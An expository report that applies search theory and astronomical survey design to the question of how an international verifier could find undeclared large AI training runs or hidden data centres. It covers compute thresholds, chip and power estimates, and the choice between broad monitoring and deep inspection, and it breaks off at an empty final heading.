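# Wide-area monitoring versus deep inspection for finding undeclared AI training runs

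## What is being looked for, and the two ways of looking

Several groups of researchers have proposed international agreements that would cap the size of AI training runs. Companies and states would declare their large runs, and a verifier would look for undeclared ones. The verifier could be an international inspectorate, a single state or a group of states. The operator is whoever runs the data centre or the training run. No verifier has the money or staff to examine every building thoroughly, so it has to choose between checking many places lightly and checking a few closely.

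### Training runs and the hardware under them

A training run is the long computation that produces an AI model. Software feeds the model enormous amounts of text or other data and adjusts the model's internal numbers, often billions of them, a little at a time until its outputs improve. A run's size is usually measured by the total number of arithmetic operations it uses, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Hardware speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). The two measures are easy to confuse, and proposals set limits on both.

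Specialised chips do this arithmetic. Because chips differ in speed, analysts commonly measure capacity in H100-equivalents, based on Nvidia's H100, which has a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. For example, 4,000 chips that are each two and a half times as fast as an H100 equal 10,000 H100-equivalents.

A single H100 working at a realistic pace would need roughly 800 years to perform 10²⁵ operations. Operators therefore use thousands of chips at once, and the chips have to exchange results constantly. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) worked out the physical requirements of such a cluster in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, which asks whether a state could hide one on the seabed. The racks have to stand close together because copper cables between them reach about 3 metres and the optical cables for the first layer of switches reach about 50.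 The chips in a cluster of 100,000 H100s draw about 70 megawatts (MW), and the total is about 150 MW with servers and switches included. Nearly all of that power becomes heat that a cooling system has to remove. The cluster also needs people nearby. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, the cluster suffered 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours.

A large training run leaves physical traces, so most proposals focus on hardware. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* argues for this focus on the grounds that advanced AI requires computing power, which outsiders can detect and measure, whereas data and algorithms are easy to copy and share.

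### From a threshold to a building

A compute threshold is the amount of computation above which an operator must report a run, or may not carry it out at all. A verifier cannot photograph a number of FLOP, so the threshold has to become a number of chips and a quantity of electricity. The conversion is one division:

chips needed = threshold ÷ (useful speed per chip × duration of the run)

If each H100 runs at 40% of its peak speed, losing the rest to waiting for data and other chips, it performs 4×10¹⁴ useful operations per second. Ten thousand H100s would then perform 4×10¹⁸ per second and reach 10²⁵ FLOP in 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) puts the power draw of such a facility at about 10 MW; scaling down the seabed estimate gives 15 MW. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP would need 1,000 chips and 1 to 1.5 MW over the same 29 days. At the same assumed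 speed, Meta's 16,384 chips would have performed about 3×10²⁵ operations in their 54 days.

Proposals differ on where to set the threshold. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight, four of which name figures. The lowest figures are in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It would ban runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring from 10²². Al Ramiah and colleagues would set the threshold at 10²⁵. *A Narrow Path*, by Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human*, by Aguirre, would ban runs above 10²⁷ and license those from 10²⁵. Existing laws in the European Union and three US states use 10²⁵ and 10²⁶.

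| Threshold (FLOP) | H100s needed for a 29-day run | Approximate power | Who uses the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² | 10 | 10–15 kW | Scher and colleagues (monitoring) |
| 10²⁴ | 1,000 | 1–1.5 MW | Scher and colleagues (ban) |
| 10²⁵ | 10,000 | 10–15 MW | Al Ramiah and colleagues (ban); Miotti and colleagues, Aguirre (licence); EU law (notification) |
| 10²⁶ | 100,000 | 100–150 MW | California, New York and Illinois laws |
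| 10²⁷ | 1,000,000 | 1–1.5 GW | Miotti and colleagues, Aguirre (ban) |

The top row describes a couple of servers, and the bottom row describes a campus that uses as much power as a large power station produces. Satellite methods become less effective below around 10 MW, so the choice of threshold largely determines whether wide-area searching can work at all. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the threshold for their ban is low, noting that DeepSeek-R1, at about 4×10²⁴ FLOP, and gpt-oss-120B, at about 5×10²⁴ FLOP, already exceed it. They chose a cautious threshold because nobody knows what scale of training is dangerous, and because better algorithms keep getting more capability from the same amount of computation.

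The table uses 29 days for convenience, but an operator hiding a run could take longer. A thousand H100s running for nine and a half months also reach 10²⁵ FLOP, at a tenth of the power. This is a reason to limit capacity as well as total computation. *A Narrow Path* would license any cluster above 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, about 100 H100s at peak speed, and ban those above 10¹⁹, about 10,000. Scher and colleagues propose the strictest limit and would allow no more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. Together, these chips cost around $500,000 in 2025. Sixteen H100s would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, so the rule leaves a wide margin, but it requires the verifier to find very small clusters.

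The power column will also overstate what a run needs on newer equipment because, as Koopmanschap and Barten point out, a given amount of computation fits into smaller facilities as chips improve.

### What operators must report today

No treaty yet limits training runs, and existing reporting duties come from EU and US state law. In the EU, a provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks after a model passes 10²⁵ FLOP or it becomes known that it will, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce this duty with fines. The duty applies only to providers who place models on the EU market.

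As of 16 September 2026, the United States had no single federal law aimed at developers of highly capable AI and no broad duty of disclosure (Merken and Scarcella, 2026, *Explainer-Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*). Later that month, six AI companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump covering internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

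State law goes further. California's SB 53 covers anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that Illinois's law and New York's amended law take effect on 1 January 2027, with heavier duties for developers whose revenue exceeds $500 million. Much of what developers then report is safety incidents, which are due within 72 hours in Illinois and New York and within 15 days in California, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

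*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes California's approach as trusting companies to design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence, while empowering government bodies to verify the companies' claims. This checking starts from a disclosure, so a developer who discloses nothing gives the state little to check.

The UN board describes a stricter scheme in which developers would notify a government or international body before a large run, and companies that rent out computing power would confirm the notification before granting access. This could stop a customer who rents chips but would do much less to stop an operator who owns them. The board warns that self-reporting does not replace outside verification.

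Searches for undeclared sites under an agreement have so far only been proposed, though intelligence agencies may search in private. Scher and colleagues say that the political will for their treaty does not exist. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computations that took effect today, but probably could after five years of serious effort. On 24 November 2026, Shih, Song and colleagues, in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, were still calling for more research and testing before the two countries could settle on practical arrangements.

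### Hidden sites and hidden runs

An operator who wants to train in secret can build or convert a hidden site, meaning a data centre that the verifier does not know about or does not recognise as one. Alternatively, the operator can conduct a hidden run by using a data centre on the verifier's list and misreporting what its chips are doing. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) makes this distinction between unauthorised data centres and unauthorised training. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) also separates the goal of accounting for the use of every known data centre from the goal of establishing that nobody has a hidden one or a large scattered collection of chips.

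Finding a hidden run and finding a hidden site are different search problems. For a hidden run, the verifier knows the address, but it is hard to tell forbidden training from other heavy work on the same chips, such as running models that respond to users. The verifier has no list of places to check for a hidden site, and the candidates include every warehouse and factory with a big enough electricity supply.

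To find hidden sites, the proposals rely on satellite and aerial images, electricity records, signals intelligence, and customs and financial data. To find hidden runs, they rely on resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, sensors on power lines and network cables, and logs kept by the chips. Inspectors can also rerun part of a declared computation to see whether it gives the declared result. Whistleblowers and electricity data may expose either kind of violation, although it is hard to determine how much a power meter can reveal about the work inside a building.

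A state can also watch a rival's territory by satellite without the rival's consent, but it needs that consent to send inspectors into a server hall. Harack and colleagues conclude that methods needing no cooperation are of limited use for checking computations, because one state cannot reliably see in detail what another's chips are doing. Consent may not be enough, though. Wasil and colleagues think data-centre inspections would probably catch an unauthorised run only if the agreement also required chips that log their own activity. Without such logs, an inspector sees much the same thing whichever program is running.

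Koopmanschap and Barten found that the eight proposals give more attention to cheating at monitored facilities than to finding hidden capacity. They also expect the search for hidden capacity to fail first as thresholds drop. The success of a monitoring regime would then depend on finding hidden sites, because a regime that cannot find them "monitors only the compute that actors choose to show."

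### Checking many places weakly or a few places well

Wide-area monitoring checks many places with a cheap method that often misses what is there, while deep inspection checks few places with an expensive method that rarely misses. Either approach can be used to look for hidden sites or hidden runs, though in practice wide-area monitoring is often used for hidden sites and deep inspection for hidden runs. Simple power meters in every known data centre, for example, would be wide-area monitoring for hidden runs, and a surprise visit to a suspicious warehouse would be deep inspection for a hidden site.

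Any check has a hit rate, the probability that it flags a site that is in violation, and a false-alarm rate, the probability that it flags a site that is not. A method can do well on one and badly on the other. For example, flagging every building in the country gives a perfect hit rate but is useless because it also flags every site that is not in violation.

Suppose, for illustration, that five of 1,000 candidate sites are in violation, and the budget covers either a weak check of all 1,000 or a thorough inspection of 20 picked at random. If the weak check has a hit rate of 20%, it flags one of the five violators on average. The inspections have a hit rate of 95% but cover only a fiftieth of the sites, so they find 0.095 violators on average, less than a tenth as many. The weak check would find more violators on average than the inspections as long as its hit rate stayed above 1.9%.

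A hit rate that low is plausible because many methods have a detection floor, a size or signal strength below which they find almost nothing. If all five violators are below it, covering 1,000 sites would find almost none of them. With a false-alarm rate of 2%, the weak check would also flag about 20 innocent sites along with the guilty one, and somebody would have to visit them to tell which was guilty.

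The example also assumes that violators are spread at random and stay put. The question is therefore which method finds more of them on a fixed budget, and whether the answer stays the same when an operator knows how the verifier searches and hides accordingly.

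## How search theory divides a fixed effort

Search theory studies how to look for something with limited means. It began in the Second World War, when the US Navy needed to use its planes and ships efficiently to find German submarines. *Search Theory* (Morse, 1974) dates the first results to a May 1942 report by the Navy research group that Morse directed. Bernard Koopman, a mathematician in the group, wrote a fuller account in 1946. It was confidential at first, but he later published its results on dividing effort in *The Theory of Search* (1957).

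The Navy had a problem similar to the verifier's. A submarine was somewhere in a large area, the aircraft had a fixed number of flying hours, and a crew could fly close to the submarine without noticing it.

### Sweep width and coverage

A crew flying in a straight line is more likely to notice a submarine near its track than one far to the side. Let p(x) be the probability of detecting a submarine at a sideways distance x from the track. Adding up p(x) over all distances on both sides gives the sweep width, W:

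W = ∫ p(x) dx

Sweep width combines a sensor's reach and reliability in one number. A radar that detects every submarine within 5 km on either side has a sweep width of 10 km, and so does one that detects half of the submarines within 10 km on either side. If submarines are scattered evenly over the sea, one pass with either radar finds the same number on average.

Morse held that the only safe way to learn the sweep width W is to measure it under realistic conditions. The searcher marks out a band of sea of width D, scatters T dummy targets over it and sends a crew down the middle. If the crew spots n of them, W is about nD/T. For example, a crew that spots 30 of 90 dummies in a band 30 km wide has a sweep width of 10 km. When the Navy compared its radar planes with the manufacturer's laboratory figures, the real sweep width was between a third and a half of what the manufacturer claimed.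 The laboratory had used a well-tuned set and an expert operator, while the planes carried worn sets and tired operators.

Sweep width times the distance flown gives the area effectively searched, and dividing that by the whole area A gives the coverage. An aircraft flying at speed v for a time T travels a distance vT, so:

coverage = WvT/A

A coverage of 1 means the aircraft has swept an area equal in size to the search area, though it may have passed over some parts twice and others not at all.

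### The random-search formula

To get from coverage to a probability of success, suppose the aircraft's track wanders over the area at random. Cut the track, of total length L = vT, into n short pieces. The target is equally likely to be anywhere, so each piece has a chance of WL/(nA) of finding it and a chance of 1 − WL/(nA) of missing it. If the pieces succeed or fail independently, the chance that all of them miss is:

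(1 − WL/(nA))ⁿ

As the pieces become shorter and more numerous, this approaches exp(−WL/A). The probability of finding the target is therefore:

P = 1 − exp(−WvT/A)

The aircraft finds the target 63% of the time at a coverage of 1, 86% at a coverage of 2 and 95% at a coverage of 3. Each added unit of effort raises the chance of detection by less than the last because more of the track crosses water the aircraft has already searched.

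An aircraft flying perfectly spaced parallel lanes, with a sensor that detected everything within its range and nothing beyond it, would be certain to find the target at a coverage of 1. Human lookouts gradually become less likely to spot a target as its distance increases, and for them Morse's formula for parallel lanes gives a 79% chance at the same coverage. Morse still advised planners to expect a result close to the figure for random search, because small navigation errors are enough to ruin a pattern of lanes.

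The formula also works for separate sites. Morse describes people looking for a particular book on shelves arranged in no order. They scan ρ books a minute, where ρ is between 100 and 200, and their chance of finding the book among N books after t minutes is about 1 − exp(−ρt/N). The measured ρ allows for time lost on wrong books. For a verifier searching buildings, ρ becomes the number of buildings checked per month multiplied by the hit rate.

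### What a sensor is worth

W and v appear in the formula only as a product, the area swept per hour. An aircraft with a sweep width of 10 km flying at 200 km/h sweeps 2,000 square kilometres an hour, and one with a sweep width of 4 km flying at 800 km/h sweeps 3,200. In ten hours over an area of 20,000 square kilometres, the aircraft with the better sensor finds the target 63% of the time and the faster one 80% of the time.

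Searching faster usually reduces sensitivity somewhat. A crew that flies faster has less time to look at each patch of sea, and for visual search from low altitude Morse finds that the sweep width W is proportional to 1/√v. Doubling the speed narrows the sweep by 29% but still raises the area swept per hour by 41%. Binoculars make a lookout more likely to recognise a submarine that is in view, but they narrow the view and slow the scanning, so they can make the search worse overall. A second lookout in the same plane widens the sweep by 41%, whereas a second plane on its own track doubles the area searched.

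The same multiplication explains why the weak check did better in the earlier example of 1,000 candidate sites. The weak check was equivalent to 200 perfect checks, while the inspections were equivalent to only 19. But the product is zero if either factor is zero, so an aircraft that cannot detect submerged submarines will not find one by flying faster.

### Dividing effort between places

Morse shows that when the target is equally likely to be anywhere, the best plan is to spread the effort evenly. Usually, though, the searcher has reason to suspect some places more than others. Koopman (1953), in *The Optimum Distribution of Effort*, considered how to divide limited effort between two related tasks, and the wartime work covers any number of places.

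Let pᵢ be the probability, in the searcher's judgement, that the target is in place i. These probabilities together form the prior. Let xᵢ be the effort spent in place i, and let aᵢ measure how much a unit of effort achieves there. The random-search formula makes the chance of detecting a target that is in place i equal to 1 − exp(−aᵢxᵢ). With total effort X, the problem is to:

maximise Σ pᵢ(1 − exp(−aᵢxᵢ)), subject to Σ xᵢ = X and xᵢ ≥ 0

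According to the survey *Search Games* (Hohzaki, 2016), this problem is now known as Koopman's problem and is considered the origin of research on resource allocation in general.

The solution comes from comparing what a little more effort would achieve in each place. In place i it would add pᵢaᵢ exp(−aᵢxᵢ) per unit. If this return were higher in one searched place than in another, moving some effort to the better place would raise the total. At the best division, then, the return must have the same value, λ, in every place that receives effort. Setting pᵢaᵢ exp(−aᵢxᵢ) = λ and solving for xᵢ gives:

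xᵢ = max(0, (1/aᵢ) ln(aᵢpᵢ/λ))

The maximum with zero means that places where aᵢpᵢ is below λ get no effort, because even the first moment of searching there would return less than λ. To find λ, the searcher starts with a high value and lowers it until the efforts add up to X.

*On the true detection probability of the uniformly optimal search plan* (Hong, 2025) describes the optimal plan as following the highest "rate of return". The searcher starts where the next hour has the best chance of success. Each hour without a find makes that place less promising. Once it is no better than the second-best place, the searcher divides time between the two. The searcher adds other places in the same way, and may never search some of them.

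A search that finds nothing lowers the probability that the target is in the searched area. The U.S. Coast Guard's *The Theory of Search* (1996) gives the example of an area with a 60% chance of containing the target. A crew searches it with a 75% chance of detecting the target if it is there. If the crew finds nothing, 15 of the 60 percentage points remain. The unsearched areas keep their 40, so the chance that the target is in the searched area is now 15 out of 55, or about 27%.

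### A worked example

Suppose the target is in place A with probability 0.7 and in place B with probability 0.3. Let a = 1 in both places, and let the searcher have two units of effort. The solution puts 1.42 units in A and 0.58 in B, with λ = 0.169. The table compares this with two simpler plans.

| Effort in A and B | Chance of detection if the target is in A | Chance of detection if the target is in B | Overall chance |
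|---|---|---|---|
| 1.42 and 0.58 (optimum) | 76% | 44% | 66% |
| 1 and 1 | 63% | 63% | 63% |
| 2 and 0 | 86% | 0% | 61% |

The even split does almost as well as the optimum, and would need only about 9% more effort to match its overall chance of detection. Putting all the effort in A does worst, even though A is more than twice as likely as B. But if the total effort were less than 0.85 units, the optimum would be to put it all in A.

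How much effort a place should get depends on its size as well as its probability of containing the target. In one of Morse's examples, a fifth of the search area has a 40% chance of containing the target and the rest has a 60% chance. A searcher with enough effort to cover half the whole area should spend nearly half of that effort on the small part. A searcher with enough to cover only a quarter should spend it all there, even though the target is more likely to be in the large part. Similarly, a verifier could do best by starting with a small industrial zone and ignoring a province that contains more hidden sites, if they are scattered among far more buildings.

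Places that are easy to search also come first, but they should not get the most effort once the total is large enough. *The true detection probability versus the subjective detection probability* (Hong, 2026) considers two places that are equally likely to hold the target, one of which is twice as easy to search. A searcher with less than 0.35 units of effort should spend all of it in the easy place. With more than 1.39 units, the harder place should get the larger share, because by then further searching in the easy place would add little.

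A verifier usually expects more than one violator, so the probabilities for different sites need not add up to 1. Morse's version for separate sites allows for this, and the same rule then maximises the average number of violators found. The rule also shows when an inspection is worth the effort. In the example of 1,000 sites, an inspection took as much effort as 50 weak checks, and each site had a 0.5% chance of being in violation. Fifty weak checks with a hit rate of 20% find 0.05 violators on average. One inspection with a hit rate of 95% finds the same number on average if the site has a 5.3% chance of being in violation. Inspection is therefore the better use of effort once evidence makes a site more than ten times as likely as the average site to be in violation.

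### When to spread effort and when to concentrate it

The exponential formula assumes that the first unit of effort in a place achieves the most. An operations researcher at Esso in Paris, de Guenin (1961), in *Optimum Distribution of Effort*, considered this fairly realistic for many military searches but saw "definite drawbacks" in other uses. De Guenin's more general method makes no assumption about the form of the detection function, which is the probability of finding a target in a place as a function of the effort spent there. If bᵢ(x) is the detection function in place i and bᵢ′(x) is its slope, the condition for the best division becomes:

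pᵢbᵢ′(xᵢ) = λ in every place that receives effort

A plan that meets this condition is the best one if the curve is concave, meaning that it flattens steadily as effort increases. If the curve starts flat and rises later, a bad plan can also meet the condition, so the searcher has to compare whole plans.

The effect on breadth and depth is easiest to see with equal places. Suppose there are N places, each equally likely to contain the target, and the searcher spends x units in each of X/x of them. The chance of success is the fraction of places searched times the chance of detection in each:

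P = (X/x) × (1/N) × b(x) = (X/N) × b(x)/x

The total effort X and the number of places N are fixed, so the best plan is the one with the highest b(x)/x, the probability of detection per unit of effort when each searched place gets effort x. With a concave detection function, this ratio is highest for the smallest x, so the searcher should spread the effort over every place. If detection is unlikely until the effort in a place passes some threshold, the ratio peaks near that threshold, and the searcher should search fewer places with about that much effort in each.

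The table gives the chance of success with 100 equal places and 100 units of effort under three detection functions. In the first column of results, effort has steadily diminishing returns, with b(x) = 1 − exp(−x). In the second, signals arrive at random at the same average rate, but the searcher acts only after two of them. In the third, the searcher learns nothing from fewer than 4 units in a place and always finds a target there with 4.

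| Plan | Diminishing returns | Two signals needed | Nothing below 4 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unit in each of 100 places | 63% | 26% | 0% |
| About 1.8 units in each of 56 places | 47% | 30% | 0% |
| 4 units in each of 25 places | 24.5% | 23% | 25% |

With diminishing returns, a searcher who spreads the effort finds the target more than two and a half times as often as one who concentrates it. With a threshold of 4 units, a searcher who spreads the effort finds nothing. When a second signal is required, the best plan is between the two and leaves 44 places unsearched.

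Both shapes are plausible for data centres. The first satellite image of a building probably reveals more than the tenth, which suggests diminishing returns. Inspections of computing work seem closer to a threshold shape. Since inspectors learn little without logs from the chips, many low-effort visits could achieve less than a few visits with the right equipment.

A threshold also makes it harder to plan a search whose length is uncertain. Hong's 2026 paper restates a theorem that, for separate places, a concave detection function guarantees a plan that is the best possible whenever the search stops. Without concavity, there may be no such plan. Suppose place A has a 40% chance of containing the target and takes 4 units to search, while place B has a 60% chance and takes 5. A searcher with 4 units should search A, and one with 5 should search B. But a searcher who spends 4 units on A and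 then receives one more doesn't have enough left to search B.

A detection floor based on site size differs from a threshold in effort. If satellites cannot recognise data centres below a certain size, aᵢ is zero for those sites no matter how many images the verifier buys. Koopman's solution then gives them no satellite time, even if they are the most likely places to find a violation, so the verifier needs another method to find them.

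### Conditions the solution depends on

Koopman's solution assumes that the target stays where it is, that the searcher knows the detection function and has a sound prior, that misses are independent and that the target does not react to the search. (Operators of hidden data centres can react, which calls for a different theory.)

Morse shows that the random-search formula still holds if a target wanders at random inside a closed area. If the target can drift out of the area, the chance of finding it at a coverage of 1 falls from 63% to as little as 49% in the cases that Morse tabulates. A data centre stays in place, but a training run may end before a verifier finds it. A verifier that achieves a coverage of 0.5 each month has a 39% chance of catching a run that lasts one month, and a 95% chance of finding a hidden site that operates for six months if the misses are independent.

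A searcher can multiply two searches' chances of missing only if the searches are independent. In the Coast Guard's example, searches with detection probabilities of 60% and 70% both miss the target 0.4 × 0.3 = 12% of the time, so at least one finds it 88% of the time. If the same disguise defeats both searches, the second adds much less.

Errors in the detection function lower the real chance of success without the searcher noticing. If the true sweep width is half the assumed one, a random search planned for a coverage of 1 achieves only 0.5, and its chance of success falls from 63% to 39%. The Navy could find its true sweep width with dummy targets. A verifier would need a similar trial, such as asking analysts to find real data centres without telling them the locations.

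### When the searcher's beliefs are wrong

The prior is harder to test because it is a judgement about a single case. A given submarine sinks only once, so nobody can check how often it would end up in each place. Hong therefore distinguishes two probabilities of success. The subjective probability is an average over the searcher's beliefs, such as the 66% in the worked example. The true probability depends on where the target actually is, and in the example it is 76% if the target is in A and 44% if it is in B.

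The plan with the highest subjective probability of success can have a lower true chance of success than another plan. In one of Hong's examples, the searcher gives place A a probability of two-thirds, and the target is there. The searcher's plan is the best one given that belief, while a rival plan puts more effort into A, as if its probability were four-fifths. With two units of effort, the searcher would estimate a 65% chance of success for the original plan and 63% for the rival, but the true chances are 74% and 82%. The earlier paper shows that, under mild conditions, some other prior would always have led to a better true result.

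This is partly hindsight, because a plan that put more effort in the right place would always have done better. Hong's 2026 paper acknowledges this and shows that no method can produce the plan with the highest true probability of finding the target. That plan would put all the effort where the target is, which the searcher doesn't know.

It is more useful for a verifier to know how wrong the prior can be before it does harm. In the worked example, the optimum beats the even split only if the real chance that the target is in A is above 60%. If the searcher has the two places reversed and the real chance is 30%, the optimum succeeds 53% of the time and the even split 63%. If the prior is right, the even split gives up three percentage points, but its chance of success is the same wherever the target is. Hong proves this more generally for a uniform prior and a detection function that is the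 same everywhere. A verifier with little idea where to look therefore has a reason to search broadly even when it has some suspicions.

Disagreement between sources raises a similar problem. Suppose one intelligence agency is 99% sure that a site is in place A rather than place B, another gives A only 17%, and the verifier trusts the first agency three times as much. The verifier can average the two beliefs and make one plan, or make a plan for each agency and average the plans. Hong uses these figures to show that averaging the plans can do better. With five units of effort and a = 1, it finds a site in A 98% of the time, against 96% for averaging the beliefs. But Hong's example assumes the site is where the more confident agency expects it. If the site were in B, averaging the plans would find it only 62% of the time, against 84%, so the example is a weak reason to prefer that method.

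Hong proves that even with a poor prior, the true probability of success approaches 1 as effort grows, as long as the prior does not rule out the real location and enough effort there would eventually reveal the target. A searcher following the plan never looks in a place they give a probability of zero. If the probability is low but not zero, the delay can still be long. With two places and a = 1, a searcher who gives the correct place a probability of 1% will spend 4.6 units of effort on the other place before looking in the correct one, where the same effort would have found the target 99% of the time.

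## Why sky surveys often favour wide, shallow searches

Astronomers who plan a survey of the sky also have to choose between breadth and depth. A telescope has a fixed amount of observing time and covers only a small patch of sky at once, called its field of view. Astronomers can point it at a few patches for long enough to detect faint sources, or move it quickly over many patches and detect only bright ones. The quick survey often finds more sources, but the argument for this relies on some assumptions that do not hold for data centres.

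### How noise and source counts decide the question

Let t be the dwell time, meaning the time the telescope spends on each patch. Random noise pushes the reading up at some moments and down at others. Averaging over a longer time cancels more of it, and what remains falls as 1/√t. A source has to stand out from the noise, so the faintest brightness the telescope can detect follows the same rule:

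S_min ∝ t^(−1/2)

A telescope that stays four times as long can detect sources half as bright.

How much this helps depends on how many faint sources there are. Suppose the number of sources brighter than S in each patch is proportional to S^(−α). If α is 1, lowering the limit to a tenth of its old value brings in ten times as many sources. If α is 2, it brings in a hundred times as many. Putting S_min in place of S gives:

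detections per patch ∝ t^(α/2)

In a total time T, the telescope visits T/t patches, so:

total detections ∝ (T/t) × t^(α/2) = T × t^(α/2 − 1)

Shorter dwells find more sources when α is below 2, because the exponent is then negative, but when α is above 2, faint sources are so numerous that longer dwells find more. This matches the earlier rule about concave detection functions, because t^(α/2) flattens as t grows only if α is below 2.

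For sources spread evenly through space, α is 3/2. Brightness falls with the square of distance, so a telescope that can detect sources a quarter as bright can see a given kind of source twice as far away, which means it searches eight times the volume. In general, the range scales as S^(−1/2) and the volume as S^(−3/2). A mixture of weak and powerful sources has the same slope because each kind follows it separately.

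Total detections then scale as t^(−1/4). An astronomer who spends one sixteenth as long on each patch covers 16 times as much sky and gets an eighth as many detections per patch, so the total doubles. *The Caltech-NRAO Stripe 82 Survey (CNSS) Paper I* (2016) gives the same result in terms of volume, with a fixed time divided among N patches multiplying the volume searched by N^(1/4). This advantage is weak, since a tenfold gain would take 10,000 times as many patches.

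Moving the telescope also takes time. Macquart (2014), in *Optimization of Survey Strategies for Detecting Slow Radio Transients*, accounted for this and found that the best number of patches is about a quarter of the total time divided by the time per move. The telescope then observes each patch for about three times as long as it takes to move. If each move takes a minute and the survey lasts 10,000 minutes, the best plan finds 5.7 times as many sources as staring at one patch. Inspectors similarly lose a fixed amount of time to travel, which limits how short their visits should be.

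### What buys the extra depth

The cut-off of 2 comes from the square-root law. If the faintest detectable signal instead falls as effort^(−γ), the same steps give total detections proportional to effort^(γα − 1), and a wide, shallow search detects more when α is below 1/γ.

Telescope size is an example with a different γ. Doubling a dish's area halves both the faintest brightness it can detect and its field of view, so γ is 1 and a smaller dish detects more only if α is below 1. *The Fluence and Distance Distributions of Fast Radio Bursts* (2016) applied this to fast radio bursts, which are radio flashes lasting around a thousandth of a second. The observations available then pointed to an α between 0.66 and 0.96, which favoured small dishes with wide fields. *Optimization of Radio Array Telescopes to Search for Fast Radio Bursts* (2020) finds the same cut-off for the most cost-efficient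 design.

At α = 3/2, then, an astronomer finds more sources by spending less time on each patch of sky, but also by using a bigger dish. Whether a wider search finds more depends on what the searcher gives up to widen it.

The counts can also depart from the 3/2 law. In the simulations in *Extragalactic Transients in the Era of Wide-Field Radio Surveys* (2015), only bright sources follow it, partly because distant sources belong to an earlier period of the universe. If all the sources are far away, Macquart's calculation gives zero detections until the survey is sensitive enough to reach the nearest one, so a shallow survey may find nothing. Planners of the Cherenkov Telescope Array, a gamma-ray observatory, took this into account. *Science with the Cherenkov Telescope Array* (2017) argues for a shallow survey of a quarter of the sky, provided it is still more than ten times as sensitive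 as two existing instruments.

### Wide and targeted searches for alien signals

*Strategies for Maximizing Detection Rate in Radio SETI* (Houston, Siemion and Croft, 2021) compares 29 existing and proposed telescopes by the number of radio signals from other civilisations that each would be expected to detect per year. It assumes that one star system in a million deliberately transmits a signal about as strong as that of the former Arecibo radar in Puerto Rico (10¹³ watts in the direction of the beam). It also assumes that each transmitter sweeps its beam around the sky every 30 days and that there are two receiving sites.

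A telescope observes a cone of space, and the number of stars in that cone is proportional to the field of view times the cube of the range. Under these assumptions, a telescope needs 41,100 stars in view at once to average one detection a year. The table gives some results, with range in parsecs (one parsec is 3.26 light years).

| Telescope | Field of view (square degrees) | Range (parsecs) | Stars in view | Expected detections per year |
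|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green Bank (one large dish) | 0.018 | 92 | 0.21 | 0.000005 |
| FAST (one very large dish) | 0.037 | 247 | 11 | 0.0003 |
| ASKAP (36 small dishes) | 32 | 36 | 23 | 0.0006 |
| LASA (concept, 512 small antenna tiles) | 707 | 32 | 305 | 0.007 |
| SKA2-Mid (proposed, 2,000 dishes) | 12 | 793 | 73,500 | 1.8 |
| MFAA-250 (proposed, 250 antenna stations) | 100 | 553 | 219,000 | 5.3 |

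ASKAP has little more than half of Green Bank's collecting area and 40% of its range, but its field of view is 1,800 times as wide and it is expected to make about 100 times as many detections. The best instruments in the table combine a wide field with a long range. Making ten times as many detections takes ten times the field of view or only about five times the sensitivity. But field of view has usually been easier to increase, because an array of small dishes has the wide field of a single dish and, with enough computing power, the sensitivity of the dishes' combined area.

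The guess of one transmitter per million stars determines the absolute numbers but not the ranking. If it is right, the best existing telescope in the comparison would make one detection about every 200 years on average.

Houston and colleagues treat a targeted search as a special case of a wide one. A telescope pointed at a chosen star also observes every other star in its cone, so the target adds only one to the count. That extra star matters more for Green Bank, which has on average 0.21 stars within range in a random direction. Pointing it at a star within range raises the count to 1.21 and its expected detections almost sixfold, but ASKAP would still be ahead by a factor of 19.

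The comparison also assumes that every star is equally likely to transmit. *The Breakthrough Listen Search for Intelligent Life* (2017), which reports a search of 692 nearby stars, criticises the standard score for such surveys on the same grounds, because observing a known star may be more valuable than observing empty sky. Houston and colleagues accept that good evidence about particular stars could justify targeting them. A verifier could get similar evidence about possible training sites from power lines or chip deliveries.

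Later searches have mostly confirmed that breadth is an advantage for counting. *A VERITAS/Breakthrough Listen Search for Optical Technosignatures* (2023) describes a search for flashes of light in 140 hours of data on 247 targets. If a search of the whole field in the same data had also found nothing, it would have tightened the limit on the fraction of transmitting stars about 100,000-fold.

*Breakthrough Listen's Automated Commensal Technosignature Survey with MeerKAT* (Czech, MacMahon and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that searches data the MeerKAT array in South Africa is already collecting for other astronomers. The system adds about 29,000 new stars a month, at 290 seconds each, whereas searches with single dishes usually cover a few thousand targets in total. A verifier could similarly widen its search without collecting new data by using satellite images taken for other purposes.

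*A Wideband Technosignature Search of 210,191 Nearby Main-sequence Stars* (Croft, 2026) used an existing sky survey in the same way and describes the advantage as "coverage rather than depth". Within 50 parsecs, its limit on the fraction of stars with transmitters is about four times as tight as the limit from an earlier targeted search of 1,005 stars, but it applies only to transmitters about 46,000 times as powerful as those covered by the earlier limit. The two searches also covered different kinds of signal, so neither replaces the other.

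### The record from fast radio bursts

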